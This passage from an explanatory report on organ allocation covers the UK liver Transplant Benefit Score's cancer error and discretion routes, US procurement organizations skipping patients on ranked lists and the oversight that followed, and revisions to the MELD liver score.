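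A working group recommended replacing the registry-based reference curves with curves built from published research. For cancer, it used the survival of people who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never had one. In simulation, 15% of livers then went to cancer patients, and deaths hardly changed (48 instead of 49). Estimated total life-years fell by about 5%, from 4,086 to 3,886. The group preferred this version anyway because it had already ruled out any version that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, a judgment about fairness that could not be derived from the formula.

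The paper acknowledges that the same change moved livers toward older patients, because people with HCC are older on average. NHSBT updated the curves and weights on October 4, 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began. In April 2025, the patient organizations were still asking whether the change had worked.

Doctors argued over the cancer problem in *The Lancet* in 2023. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the score by arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer on the list, and it is a fair reason not to rush them into surgery. It doesn't explain why a tumor should improve the outlook of someone whose blood results stay the same. In another letter, Qu and Schmelzle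 pointed out that MELD, the alternative the critics favored, also has problems with cancer patients. The American system needs exceptions for that reason.

On May 23, 2023, NHSBT also set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. Its ninety-month review names the committees that had discussed the change but gives no reason for it. Concern about gaming is a plausible reason, since a center can admit a patient far more easily than it can change the patient's bilirubin, and American centers had once filled intensive care beds to gain priority. But no published evidence shows that British centers did the same.

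A software fault also altered the rankings. When NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on September 11, 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that affected how many patients appeared on the match run. Staff removed the change eight days later.

### Whether fewer people died

The best argument for the TBS is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues had simulated ranking patients by survival on the list, by survival after transplant and by the difference between the two, using records that had not been used to develop the models. Ranking by the difference did best on deaths and life-years together.

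A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes in 2018. The UK also began sending livers across the country that year, which would have helped very sick people in areas with few donors under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from this wider sharing or from a better estimate of need.

Later figures are also less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterward, the yearly figure ranged from 6% to 12%. The proportion who received a liver within a year ranged from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for those who joined in 2023–24. The pandemic and changes in donor supply affected these results, so they don't show that the score stopped working, but they do make the two-year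 result a poor guide to how the scheme has performed since.

### Getting onto the list and moving up it

The UK's National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, decides whether someone who fails the ordinary criteria may join the list, rather than whether to override a patient's score. Each of the seven liver centers has one vote, but the appealing center cannot vote, and approval takes four votes. The panel looks for a better than even chance of living five years with an acceptable quality of life. It also looks for either a risk of death above 9% within a year or a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Ordinary appeals take about five working days, while centers must answer an emergency appeal within 12 hours.

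The panel approved most of the appeals it received from 2011 to 2020, and most of the 19 it declined involved cancer. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a liver, and 90% of those were alive five years later. The national figure for routine first transplants is about 83%, but the appeal patients' median age was only 39, so one would expect them to do better. The 90% also excludes patients who never reached surgery, including ten who deteriorated and came off the list and two who died waiting.

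An approved patient joins the queue on the same terms as everyone else. Approval does not raise the TBS of, for example, a 39-year-old with a low score. Emergency appeals are different because approved patients join the "super-urgent" list, which gets the first offer of every liver. The panel approved 52 of 56 emergency appeals for adults, and these patients made up nearly half of the adults who received a liver after an appeal.

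Over time, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) has also added several ways to change a patient's rank, described in its *Registration process for liver indications requiring additional waiting time* (2025). Under one, a center can request priority for a child who is getting worse but is not yet sick enough for the super-urgent list. The country's other two children's centers and the chair of NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group must agree, normally within 72 hours. Staff then add 5,000 points of waiting time, which puts the child behind patients with hepatoblastoma, who get 9,000, and ahead of everyone ranked by TBS.

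Adults aged 60 or under with acute-on-chronic liver failure can enter the same tier. These are people with cirrhosis who have suddenly deteriorated, need intensive or high-dependency care and have less than a 50% chance of surviving 28 days.

The computer has no category for either group, so their doctors register them as having hepatoblastoma, enter the real disease as a secondary diagnosis, and explain this in a comment box. For some babies, they also enter the wrong blood group so the computer will offer livers of any blood type. The UK agency that runs the list has prescribed the false entry and its staff check each one, so nobody is deceived at the time. This differs from Germany, where doctors used false entries to promote their patients in secret. However, anyone who later analyzes the UK database without reading the comments could be misled.

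Patients with some rarer conditions can move up the list for variant syndromes. When surgeons began doing transplants for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, NHSBT agreed that these patients should get a liver offer within three months. For neuroendocrine tumors, which arise in hormone-producing cells, the target is six months. To meet these targets, a statistician works out how many extra days of waiting time a patient needs, given their blood group and weight, and staff add them.

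An adult of 31 with ordinary chronic liver disease and no need for intensive care qualifies for none of these routes, and nobody can add points to a TBS. American experience gives this rule some support, because adults with nonstandard exceptions for liver disease were probably in no more danger than their blood tests implied, and moving one patient up the list moved someone else down. But the cancer error lasted from 2018 to 2022, and during those years a doctor who could see that a patient ranked too low had no formal way to say so. Appeals would not have fixed the model, but they might have exposed the error sooner, because every center would have been sending requests for cancer patients at the same time.

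### Livers that centers still allocate

Doctors could still choose the patient for two large groups of livers. The first group comes from donors who died after their circulation stopped. If the local center declines one of these livers, it is offered to a linked center, and whichever center accepts it may give it to anyone on its list.

The second group is the "fast track." If the doctors of seven named adults turn a liver down because of its quality, or if a center declines it once surgeons have clamped the donor's blood vessels during the removal operation, every center gets the offer at the same time. When more than one accepts, the liver usually goes to the center whose patient has the highest TBS. That center may then give it to any of its compatible patients, not only the one with the highest score.

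Centers used these routes to choose recipients for about as many livers as were allocated by TBS ranking. Between March 2018 and September 2025, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers that they had accepted for the patient at the top of a TBS list. Over roughly the same period, they transplanted 777 fast-track livers and 1,699 from donors whose circulation had stopped.

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, calls the center-allocated livers a lifeline. The disease scars the bile ducts, and doctors typically diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties, so many of these patients have low scores. Doctors can use their discretion to make up for that, but a young patient who relies on this route may get a riskier organ along with an earlier transplant. A liver from a donor whose circulation has stopped is about twice as likely to fail,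 according to the policy's estimate.

Clinicians' discretion is also growing, because the score does not cover livers donated after circulatory death. About 60% of British donors now die this way, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Surgeons transplanted 17% of the livers offered from these donors in 2019–20 and 39% in the first half of 2025–26, helped by machines that pump warm, oxygenated blood through the organs before removal. All ten retrieval centers are expected to offer the technique by 2027, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* (2026). Unless the rules change, a growing share of livers will fall outside the score.

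For 15 weeks in 2020, doctors could again choose who received the other livers too. On March 27, as the pandemic spread, NHSBT's medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed that a center could use a named offer for any of its patients. The computer continued to name patients, and the ordinary rule returned on July 9. Surgeons performed 140 routine adult transplants in that time. Their outcomes would be a poor test of how discretion compares with the score in normal times, because centers were concentrating on their most urgent patients and hospitals were in crisis.

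If a patient joins the super-urgent list after another center has accepted a liver for a less urgent patient, the new patient's center may also ask the other center to give up that liver. Once the less urgent patient knows about the offer, it can be withdrawn only if both surgeons agree.

### What the review proposed

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped gather patients' views, said the review would reconsider the scheme's goal. The scheme could put the sickest patients first, favor those who would live longest with the liver, or keep ranking patients by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. In their joint statement, patient organizations asked for the use of age to be reconsidered, quality of life to be included in the score, and the calculation to be peer-reviewed and published. More than a hundred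 people signed the statement within a week.

NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two webinars on September 23, 2025, and PSC Support responded six days later. Its response cites the draft's recommendations by number, and they would change the scheme a great deal:

- a score based on need, which would add quality of life and other clinical factors to the blood tests
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
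- one system for chronic disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard exception points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process for priority as well as for entry
- a calculator with which patients and doctors could work out a score

Ranking by need would bring Britain closer to the American and Eurotransplant systems, whose scores did not favor older patients when the Edinburgh researchers tested them. It would also abandon the attempt to count years gained, which the five-year cap had already largely defeated. The exception points could give some patients too much priority, as American exceptions for HCC did for more than a decade, because British officials would have to set the size of each award using similarly uncertain evidence. The draft paired the appeals process with the option of letting centers choose the recipients for more livers. PSC Support wanted the appeals process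 immediately and insisted that it be open to everyone, whereas American patients cannot appeal for themselves.

The review committee had finished by December 2025, when Manas announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement its conclusions. Rowe, a critic of the scheme, co-wrote the Edinburgh study of age and the letter to *The Lancet* that exposed the cancer error.

Patients have reason to be cautious about how soon that will happen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still presents the TBS as the scoring system in use. PSC Support noted that some adjustments had still not been made more than five years after the responsible committees agreed on them. In November 2019, one working group recommended a separate tier for patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver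 indication requests*, which took effect on March 17, 2026, still placed those patients in the tier meant for children with hepatoblastoma.

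## Skipping patients on the ranked list

Britain's fast track for livers has written triggers, such as seven refusals because of quality, but American organ procurement organizations (OPOs) have had no such rule. When centers kept refusing an organ, OPO staff decided when to stop following the ranked list and whom to call. In 2024 they skipped waiting patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

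### How an OPO leaves the list

Suppose surgeons remove a kidney at midnight from a 62-year-old donor who had high blood pressure. The kidney slowly loses quality during its hours on ice, which doctors call cold time. The match run lists 900 patients, and the OPO sends electronic offers in rounds. The chair of the OPTN's kidney committee said a round can include a hundred offers or more (OPTN, 2025).

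By 9 a.m., the centers treating the first 80 patients have all refused the kidney. A coordinator at the OPO then phones a surgeon 300 miles away who often takes kidneys like this one. That surgeon's highest-ranked patient is 410th on the list. The surgeon accepts, and the OPO enters a bypass code for each of the 329 patients in between. The OPO never offered the kidney to those patients' doctors, most of whom would probably have refused it too.

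Sometimes the OPO offers the organ to the center rather than to a particular patient, and the surgeon picks the recipient. Federal officials call these "batched organ offers" and want the OPTN to prohibit them.

Exceptions have to go through a review board, although heart patients move up before the board decides. An organ procurement organization (OPO) can skip patients without asking permission. It has 30 days after the match run to finish recording what happened, so it may not explain the skip until weeks after the transplant. Each skip affects only one organ but can pass over hundreds of patients.

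### From rare event to routine

King, Husain and colleagues (2022), in *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, counted 1,544 kidneys that were allocated out of sequence and transplanted from 2015 to 2019, or about 309 a year. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. The 2024 count is about fifteen times the earlier yearly average.

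The increase later spread to other organs. Henson and colleagues measured it for livers, and Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured it for lungs in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, using 7,914 pairs of donors and recipients between September 2021 and June 2024. The last column of the table comes from HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* and gives the rate at the median OPO, which can differ from the national share.

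| Organ | National share out of sequence | Median OPO, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 22.6% in 2024 | 18.5% |
| Liver | 5% in 2019, 18% in 2024 | 16.1% |
| Lung | 4% before March 2023, 10% afterward | 10.7% |

For hearts, the median OPO's rate was 4.9%. Estimates for earlier years are less certain. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) puts the share for all organs at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. The 2019 figure looks low, because livers are roughly a quarter of these transplants and a 5% rate for livers alone would account for the full 1%.

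In the liver study, the share of livers that OPOs allocated out of sequence ranged from 2% to 39%, and the share that centers received out of sequence ranged from 0% to 55%. The OPOs and centers with high rates were often in the same areas. Most OPOs and centers handled at least one out-of-sequence lung, but three of the 66 lung centers performed 27% of the out-of-sequence lung transplants. Those three were large programs that also accepted more lungs from less-than-ideal donors, which explains part of the concentration.

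### Two kidneys from the same donor

The usual justification for skipping patients is that the organ was hard to place. Pairs of kidneys offer a good way to check this, because both come from the same donor and so share the same age and medical history. The study Yu describes covered 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors, each of whom gave at least one kidney that an OPO placed out of sequence. For 50.5% of these donors, the OPO placed one kidney in sequence and the other out of sequence. Transplants of the out-of-sequence kidneys from these split pairs grew 17-fold from 2020 to 2024 and made up 38.2% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants.

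Among the split pairs, OPOs began skipping patients at a median list position of 393 in 2020 and 28 in 2024. The researchers concluded that OPOs were departing from the list order almost immediately, well before anyone could know that a kidney was hard to place.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the median number of centers that received an offer before the skipping began fell much less, from 14 to 10. A surgeon who dislikes a kidney may refuse it for all of a center's patients, so the number of centers is arguably a better measure of how hard the OPO tried. The two measures could have diverged because the OPTN changed its rules in 2021 to offer kidneys first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, which mixed more centers together near the top of each list. Still, trying ten centers is a modest effort when someone on the list had accepted the donor's other kidney.

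Other results are harder to reconcile with a rescue. The out-of-sequence kidneys ranged from best to worst on the donor profile index, and their quality stayed about the same over the study. Most of the reasons doctors recorded for refusing did not concern the donor or the organ. In split pairs, 85.7% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to a different center from the other kidney. If a coordinator mainly wanted to save time, the obvious person to call was the surgeon who had just accepted the first kidney. That surgeon's center might lack a second suitable patient or a free operating team, but this is unlikely to explain six cases out of seven. The out-of-sequence kidneys in these pairs traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for the other kidneys, and spent longer on ice.

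Kidneys transplanted out of sequence worked about as well as the others. After adjustment, their recipients died at 0.84 times the rate of those who received the other kidney (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and the kidneys themselves failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). Both differences could be due to chance. Defenders of skipping can say that it did the recipients no harm, but the good results also suggest that many of these kidneys were never at risk of being discarded.

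The design provides little evidence about the other 61.8% of out-of-sequence kidneys, which came from donors who had no kidney placed by the list. Those kidneys were probably harder to place. Another limit is that two kidneys from one donor can differ, for instance if one has an extra artery or the surgeon damaged it during removal.

### Whether skipping saves organs

*Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that about one in five donated organs in the United States goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Skipping patients may be worth the unfairness if it prevents much of this waste.

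Suppose an OPO places 100 kidneys out of sequence, and 90 of them would have been transplanted anyway if the OPO had kept following the list. Skipping then redirected 90 kidneys from some patients to others and added ten transplants. The main disagreement is over how many transplants skipping adds, and no study has measured that directly.

Federal officials and the OPTN say there is no sign that skipping has a benefit. In a notice included in the Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025), the OPTN points out that organ non-use rose along with skipping, and that OPOs that skip more also tend to waste more organs. Both facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an OPO with older and sicker donors would have more organs that are hard to place and more reason to skip patients to find a surgeon who will accept them. The OPTN itself cited research showing that the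 OPOs that skipped most took more biopsies and had more low-quality kidneys. Skipping could be saving some of those organs even as the total wasted rises.

The liver study comes closer to a fair test because it adjusted for some differences between OPOs. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often an OPO skipped patients and its donor yield, a measure of how many organs it gets transplanted per donor. Skipping rates ranged from 2% to 39%, so a large benefit should have been visible. A smaller benefit could be hidden if OPOs surrounded by centers that decline many organs have to skip patients just to match other OPOs' yield.

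Nobody knows whether skipping patients reduces the number of donated lungs that go to waste. Halpern and colleagues could not tell, because they included only lungs that surgeons transplanted. They describe the donors of lungs given out of sequence as more medically complex, but the differences were small. These donors were slightly younger and less likely to have smoked. Their average oxygen measurement was 433, compared with 451 for other donors, and the researchers counted a lung as less than ideal only at 350 or below. Somewhat more of them were declared dead after their circulation stopped (14% compared with 10%).

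OPOs began to skip fewer patients in 2025, which offers another rough test. If most out-of-sequence kidneys had been rescues, the number of transplants should have fallen by nearly as much as the number of out-of-sequence placements. A news page, *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards*, reports 116 fewer kidney transplants from deceased donors than in 2024. If the national share of kidneys placed out of sequence fell from 22.6% to around 18.5%, the median OPO's share, about 830 fewer kidneys were placed out of sequence. Even if following the list caused the entire drop of 116 transplants, only about one in seven of those 830 kidneys would have been a rescue. This is only a guess at the scale, because the number of donors also changes from year to year and could have hidden a larger loss.

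Skipping patients almost certainly saves some organs, but the data on kidney pairs and liver yields make it unlikely that it saves most of the organs OPOs now place this way.

### Who gained and who was passed over

Among the split pairs of kidneys, the out-of-sequence recipients were more often older, male, White or Asian, and better educated than those who received the other kidney. More of them had private insurance (29.1% compared with 23.0%), and more received a kidney before ever starting dialysis (17.1% compared with 10.2%). Because the kidney list ranks patients mostly by waiting time, OPOs were probably passing over people who had spent years on dialysis for some who had not yet needed it.

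No one has shown that coordinators chose recipients by race or insurance. An OPO calls a center, and the centers most willing to accept an unexpected kidney may have wealthier patients. Yu says that certain OPOs and centers often work together, even when some of them are far apart. But for a skipped patient, losing a kidney because another center has a good relationship with the OPO is not obviously better than losing it because of prejudice.

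The lung recipients were healthier than those who received lungs in list order.

| Lung recipients | Out of sequence | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the match run | 86 | 10 |
| In the hospital before transplant | 14% | 33% |
| In intensive care | 5% | 19% |
| On ECMO | 1% | 8% |
| Blood type O | 57% | 45% |
| Received one lung, not two | 42% | 17% |

After adjustment for differences in donors and recipients, the out-of-sequence group had about half the odds of early rejection and left the hospital about four days sooner. Deaths within 30 days did not differ detectably. Halpern and colleagues suggest that OPOs and surgeons may be matching imperfect lungs to patients strong enough to do well with them, and keeping the best lungs for the sickest. That would be a sensible policy, but the lung score already sets a balance between urgency and survival after transplant, and a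 coordinator who skips patients for this reason changes that balance for one organ without telling anyone.

Two rows of the table make the practice look better. Patients with type O blood have long had fewer chances at a lung, and they did comparatively well here. The large share of single-lung transplants may also mean that OPOs were often trying to place one leftover lung, which most patients on the list couldn't use because they needed two.

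The harm to skipped patients is easy to exaggerate. An OPO may skip 300 patients with a single code, but only one of them could have received that kidney, and if all their surgeons would have refused it, none of them lost anything. But because the kidney was never offered to them, nobody can tell afterward which patient, if any, would have accepted it.

### Codes that hid the reason

In June 2025, the OPTN settled on a definition of allocation out of sequence that analysts could apply to its records. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, they look for any of five bypass codes:

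- 861, an operational problem at the OPO
- 862, medical urgency involving the donor
- 863, no offer because of an attempt at expedited placement
- 887, not offered because of expedited placement
- 799, "other (specify)"

Code 863 accounted for 96% of the out-of-sequence lung transplants in the study by Halpern and colleagues. It records that the OPO was in a hurry but not why. The reason could have been a failing donor, a delayed flight, the cost of waiting, or a coordinator's preference for a familiar surgeon.

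Code 799 is worse, because an OPO can type in any explanation and a researcher may miss the case. Halpern and colleagues did not count it, so their figure of 558 transplants is probably too low. But counting every 799 would make the total too high, because an OPO that runs a new match for the same organ may use the code for patients whose doctors already refused on the first run. Someone has to read the typed explanations to tell these cases apart. The OPTN's membership committee also wanted to know how often OPOs had entered 799 for patients whose centers had given a provisional yes. Those patients' doctors had shown interest in the organ, so these patients are the most likely to have missed out on one because they were skipped.

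Even accurate codes would leave gaps. An OPO can fill in the match run up to 30 days later, so the recorded times do not reliably show when it stopped following the list. Halpern and colleagues also could not identify open offers. A center may never learn that an OPO skipped its patients.

### Two agencies and one clause

OPOs say the government has given them contradictory instructions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates them and can take away their territory, wants them to pursue more donors, including older and sicker ones. When OPOs objected that they sometimes ran out of time following the list, CMS answered that the limits of the allocation system did not excuse failing to place a usable organ. The agency pointed to a clause in the Final Rule that lets a transplant program give an organ that would otherwise go to waste to any suitable patient.

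The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, later advised the OPTN that only transplant programs, not OPOs, may use this clause, and only when the organ would otherwise be wasted. A surgeon whose patient turns out to have a fever can therefore give the kidney to someone else at the same hospital, but an OPO that expects repeated refusals must keep making offers.

The department's reading fits the clause better, and the CMS statement referred to transplant programs. But an OPO told that the list was no excuse could reasonably have concluded that regulators cared more about the number of transplants than the order of patients.

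### From a directive to a dashboard

In September 2023, before the government stepped in, the OPTN board told its kidney committee to reduce out-of-sequence allocation and consider faster ways to allocate some kidneys, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024). When HRSA asked about the practice the following year, OPTN (2024) replied that departures from the ranked list were sometimes necessary to get an organ accepted and transplanted.

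On February 21, 2025, the Secretary of Health and Human Services directed the OPTN to audit the "other" codes, make bypass reasons more specific, define an organ offer, and prohibit batched offers. The directive also required a plan for enforcing the rules, public information about any experiments with faster placement, and a tool showing how often OPOs skip patients.

In its reply that March, the OPTN accepted these tasks but estimated that new rules on offers would take 19 to 36 months. Its operations and safety committee warned that the measures would not solve the whole problem, because the allocation system could not cope with increasingly complex donors. The committee wanted to add criteria for the limited cases in which an OPO could depart from the list. This was a fair point, because the directive mostly concerned how to detect and stop skipping, and a better definition of an offer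 doesn't help a coordinator trying to place a kidney that has been on ice for 15 hours.

HRSA ordered the creation of a workgroup in July, with separate teams for offers, expedited kidneys and compliance. On August 27, 2025, it launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence rates. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes the dashboard as a way for patients and researchers to help find patterns. Each OPO also gets a monthly report comparing it with the others. The report shows how many hospitals had an offer before the first skip and which hospitals received the organs placed out of sequence. If a hospital gets 3% of an OPO's organs but 12% of those placed out of sequence, the OPO should be able to explain why.

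These reports replaced a monthly review in which UNOS staff examined individual allocations and often asked OPOs for more information. HRSA ended that review because it had not led to meaningful action against rule-breaking, according to the agency's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*. Readers cannot tell from rates alone whether a particular skip was justified. HRSA acknowledged in a summary of its town halls that the committee that judges those cases has met in closed session since November 2025, so the public can now see how often an OPO skips patients but not what happens to the OPO as a result.

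### Whether skipping has fallen

The dashboard showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence in June 2025, down from about 19% of transplants in 2024. In April 2026, the OPTN's board heard that early data showed a further reduction and that closer oversight seemed to have changed behavior. *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reports that out-of-sequence allocations had fallen by more than half by early 2026.

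The dashboard cannot have caused the first part of the decline, because it did not yet exist. The February directive and critical newspaper coverage that month are more likely causes. Some of the decline could also reflect a change in record-keeping, since the official rate depends on codes that OPOs enter themselves. An OPO that stopped skipping patients and instead arranged open offers with a friendly center would improve its official rate without allocating organs more fairly.

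Patient groups have argued that lungs no longer need special measures. In a February 2026 letter about the emergency change to the lung score, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other groups wrote that skipping had "largely resolved itself." The median OPO's rate of 10.7% over the year to November 2025 does not support that claim, though a sharp fall late in the year would barely show in a 12-month figure.

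### The case for discretion

Surgeons differ in what they can safely transplant. Syed Ali Husain, a transplant researcher at NYU Langone Health, told Neergaard that some have more experience with complex anatomy or with kidneys from older, sicker donors. Such a kidney can still be better than dialysis for the right patient. One large study found a 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly their kidney patients got a transplant. If an OPO knows that the next 20 centers always refuse a certain kind of kidney, asking each of them takes time that the eventual recipient needs.

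Lisa Stocks, of the California OPO OneLegacy, described the same frustration with intestines: "We offer them but they're declined so often that it's demoralizing." Stocks had shown the refusal data to Katherine Screws, who expected to wait six months for an intestine. Screws then moved to a hospital across the country and received one within weeks. Her case suggests that showing patients this data is a fairer way for OPOs to use it, since nobody had to skip other patients for her.

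Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon in Texas who worked on the paired-kidney study, says that when outside pressures on OPOs and centers conflict, "workarounds are almost inevitable." He thinks few people dispute that some kind of rescue route is needed. Thomas Fishbein, director of MedStar Georgetown's transplant institute, told WTOP in *New public dashboard aims to track the fairness of the allocation* that fairness always has to be balanced against how quickly someone accepts the organ.

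Wilkerson, who led the OPTN's workgroup, argues that people on the waiting list should be able to trust OPOs without understanding how they operate, and to assume that departures from the ranked list are rare and have a good reason. A patient who has waited six years on dialysis cannot find out about a skip or appeal it, and did not choose to be at a center that the OPO considers slow.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should decide that an organ needs rescuing, and when. Discretion is easiest to defend late in the process, after many centers have refused the kidney and it is close to being wasted, and much harder to defend at position 28. Centers could also do more to prevent the problem by filtering out offers of organs they never accept. Only 12 of the 66 lung centers in the study by Halpern and colleagues had used offer filters.

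### A faster route that keeps the order

The OPTN has been trying to write a rule that would let OPOs place hard-to-place kidneys quickly. In 2024 it was preparing to test expedited protocols under a temporary exemption from the ordinary policy, but HRSA told it to wait. By August 2025, the OPTN had approved no protocols, and it reminded OPOs to follow the match run. The next month, its executive committee recommended extending the exemption until December 31, 2026, so that the workgroup could run trials lasting up to six months. The board would have to approve each trial (OPTN, 2025).

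The kidney committee had meanwhile drafted a national policy. The OPTN's data committee objected that nobody could enforce it, because the computer system could not establish how long a kidney had been on ice when the first offer was skipped. If the rule let an OPO leave the ordinary list after six hours on ice, for example, an auditor would need to know whether the first skipped offer came at hour five or hour seven. The kidney committee's chair added that, at the time of the offer, most kidneys had already been on ice several hours longer than the data indicated.

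This is why the definition of an offer matters. Under the workgroup's draft, a valid offer would have to go through the OPTN's computer system, name a particular donor and patient, and carry a time stamp, so a phone call to a preferred surgeon would no longer count. The OPTN (2026) says it previously tracked offers consistently only for organs that surgeons later transplanted. With records of offers for the other organs, researchers could compare organs that were transplanted after patients were skipped with those that went unused.

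In January 2026, the OPTN's board discussed a proposal called concurrent acceptance. Once a kidney qualified for the expedited route, several centers would evaluate it at the same time, within a set limit. If surgeons accepted it for the patients ranked 95th, 180th and 410th, the kidney would go to the one ranked 95th. Under current practice, it goes to whichever of them the coordinator happens to call first.

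Concurrent acceptance would save most of the time that skipping saves, and it would keep the ranked order among patients whose doctors want the organ. Its main drawback is that surgeons would spend time evaluating kidneys they usually would not get. They might respond by accepting carelessly and changing their minds later, which already happens with provisional acceptances. How well the system worked would depend largely on whether the OPTN made acceptances binding.

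There is some evidence that a planned route can work. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes one OPO that revised its expedited process for kidneys at the start of 2025. Non-use was 7% lower afterward, and kidneys were placed earlier on the list. But this compares three months with all of the previous year at a single OPO, with no comparison group. It supports running a proper trial more than it supports adopting the process.

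The rules have changed more slowly than the rates at which patients are skipped. In April 2026, parts of the workgroup's plan were still in development or on hold because they required changes to the computer system. The agenda for that August's board meeting (OPTN, 2026) scheduled a September vote on whether to send the offer policy out for public comment, which happens well before a policy takes effect. The expedited kidney route was further behind.

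HRSA is also working on a regulation that would let the Secretary of Health and Human Services enforce certain OPTN policies directly for the first time, according to HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026). If those policies include the allocation rules, and the regulation takes effect before the expedited route does, OPOs will face stronger penalties for departing from the ranked list while they still have no approved way to place a failing kidney quickly.

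## Changing the formula instead of granting exceptions

An exception corrects only one patient's score, so the next patient with the same problem needs another request. If clinicians keep making the same request, the formula is probably wrong. For this reason, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) gave liver cancer patients a fixed score. In Britain, where nobody could appeal a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), statisticians had to rebuild part of the formula.

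Changing a scoring formula involves many people. Doctors notice that certain patients are dying at scores that should indicate a low risk of death, and researchers look for the pattern in national records. Statisticians then refit the formula and simulate how it would have allocated organs from past donors. A committee, the public and a board all review the proposal before programmers update the matching software.

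The new formula applies to every patient on the day it takes effect, including patients at centers that seldom file requests, and nobody has to write or read a justification. But it adjusts for group averages, so a muscular woman gets the extra points MELD 3.0 gives women to offset misleadingly low creatinine, even though she doesn't need them, while a frail man whose creatinine is just as misleading gets none. A careful reviewer could tell those two patients apart, but the studies of liver exceptions give little reason to think reviewers usually do.

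### Sodium and sex in the liver score

As cirrhosis worsens, the body retains water, which dilutes the sodium in the blood. The original MELD formula did not include sodium, so a patient whose abdomen kept filling with fluid could be close to death and still have a modest score.

*Hyponatremia and Mortality among Patients on the Liver-Transplant Waiting List* (Kim, Biggins and colleagues, 2008) measured the error caused by leaving sodium out of the MELD score. Among 6,769 people who joined the list in 2005, the death rate rose by 21% with each MELD point and by another 5% with each one-unit drop in sodium between 140 and 125. Sodium's effect was largest in patients with low MELD scores. Of the 477 people who died within three months of joining the list in 2006, 110 would have had considerably higher scores if sodium had been counted. Some of them might have lived, but each liver they received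 would have been unavailable to another patient.

The version that the OPTN adopted in January 2016 adjusts any original score above 11:

new score = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium)

Sodium below 125 counts as 125, and sodium above 137 counts as 137. A patient with a MELD of 21 and sodium of 128 gains 11.9 points from the second term and loses 6.2 from the third, which brings the score to 27. The third term shrinks the bonus as MELD rises, and the bonus reaches zero at a MELD of 40.

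Nagai, Chau and colleagues (2018) compared the periods before and after the change in *Effects of Allocating Livers for Transplantation Based on Model for End-Stage Liver Disease–Sodium Scores on Patient Outcomes*. Deaths on the waiting list within 90 days fell by about a quarter after statistical adjustment, but better hepatitis C drugs and a growing supply of donors could explain much of that. The results for patients with very low sodium are stronger evidence that the change helped. They died at 2.66 times the rate of patients with normal sodium before the change and 1.37 times the rate afterward. A general improvement in care would not obviously help that group so much more than the others.

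The error affecting women took longer to fix. Moylan, Brady and colleagues (2008) found in *Disparities in Liver Transplantation Before and After Introduction of the MELD Score* that under MELD, 39.9% of women received a liver within three years, compared with 48.7% of men. Women were also more likely to die or become too sick for surgery. The gap in transplants existed before 2002 but was smaller.

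Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) refitted the score in *MELD 3.0* with records of 29,410 patients. If sodium is 137 and albumin is 3.5, the terms for those two tests drop out and the formula becomes:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (for women) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 6

A man with bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.5 still scores 21, while a woman with the same results scores 22.

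The new score ranked patients only slightly better overall, with a c-index of 0.869 compared with 0.862. It moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died into a higher band of scores, and women benefited most. In a simulation of allocation, 7,788 people died on the list instead of 7,850, a difference of less than 1%. These forecasts, which are not results from patients ranked under the new rule, suggest that the change mainly made the ranking fairer and would save few additional lives. Part of women's disadvantage also remains, because they are shorter on average and a higher score doesn't help a patient if the available liver is too big for her.

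### Years restored to Black kidney patients

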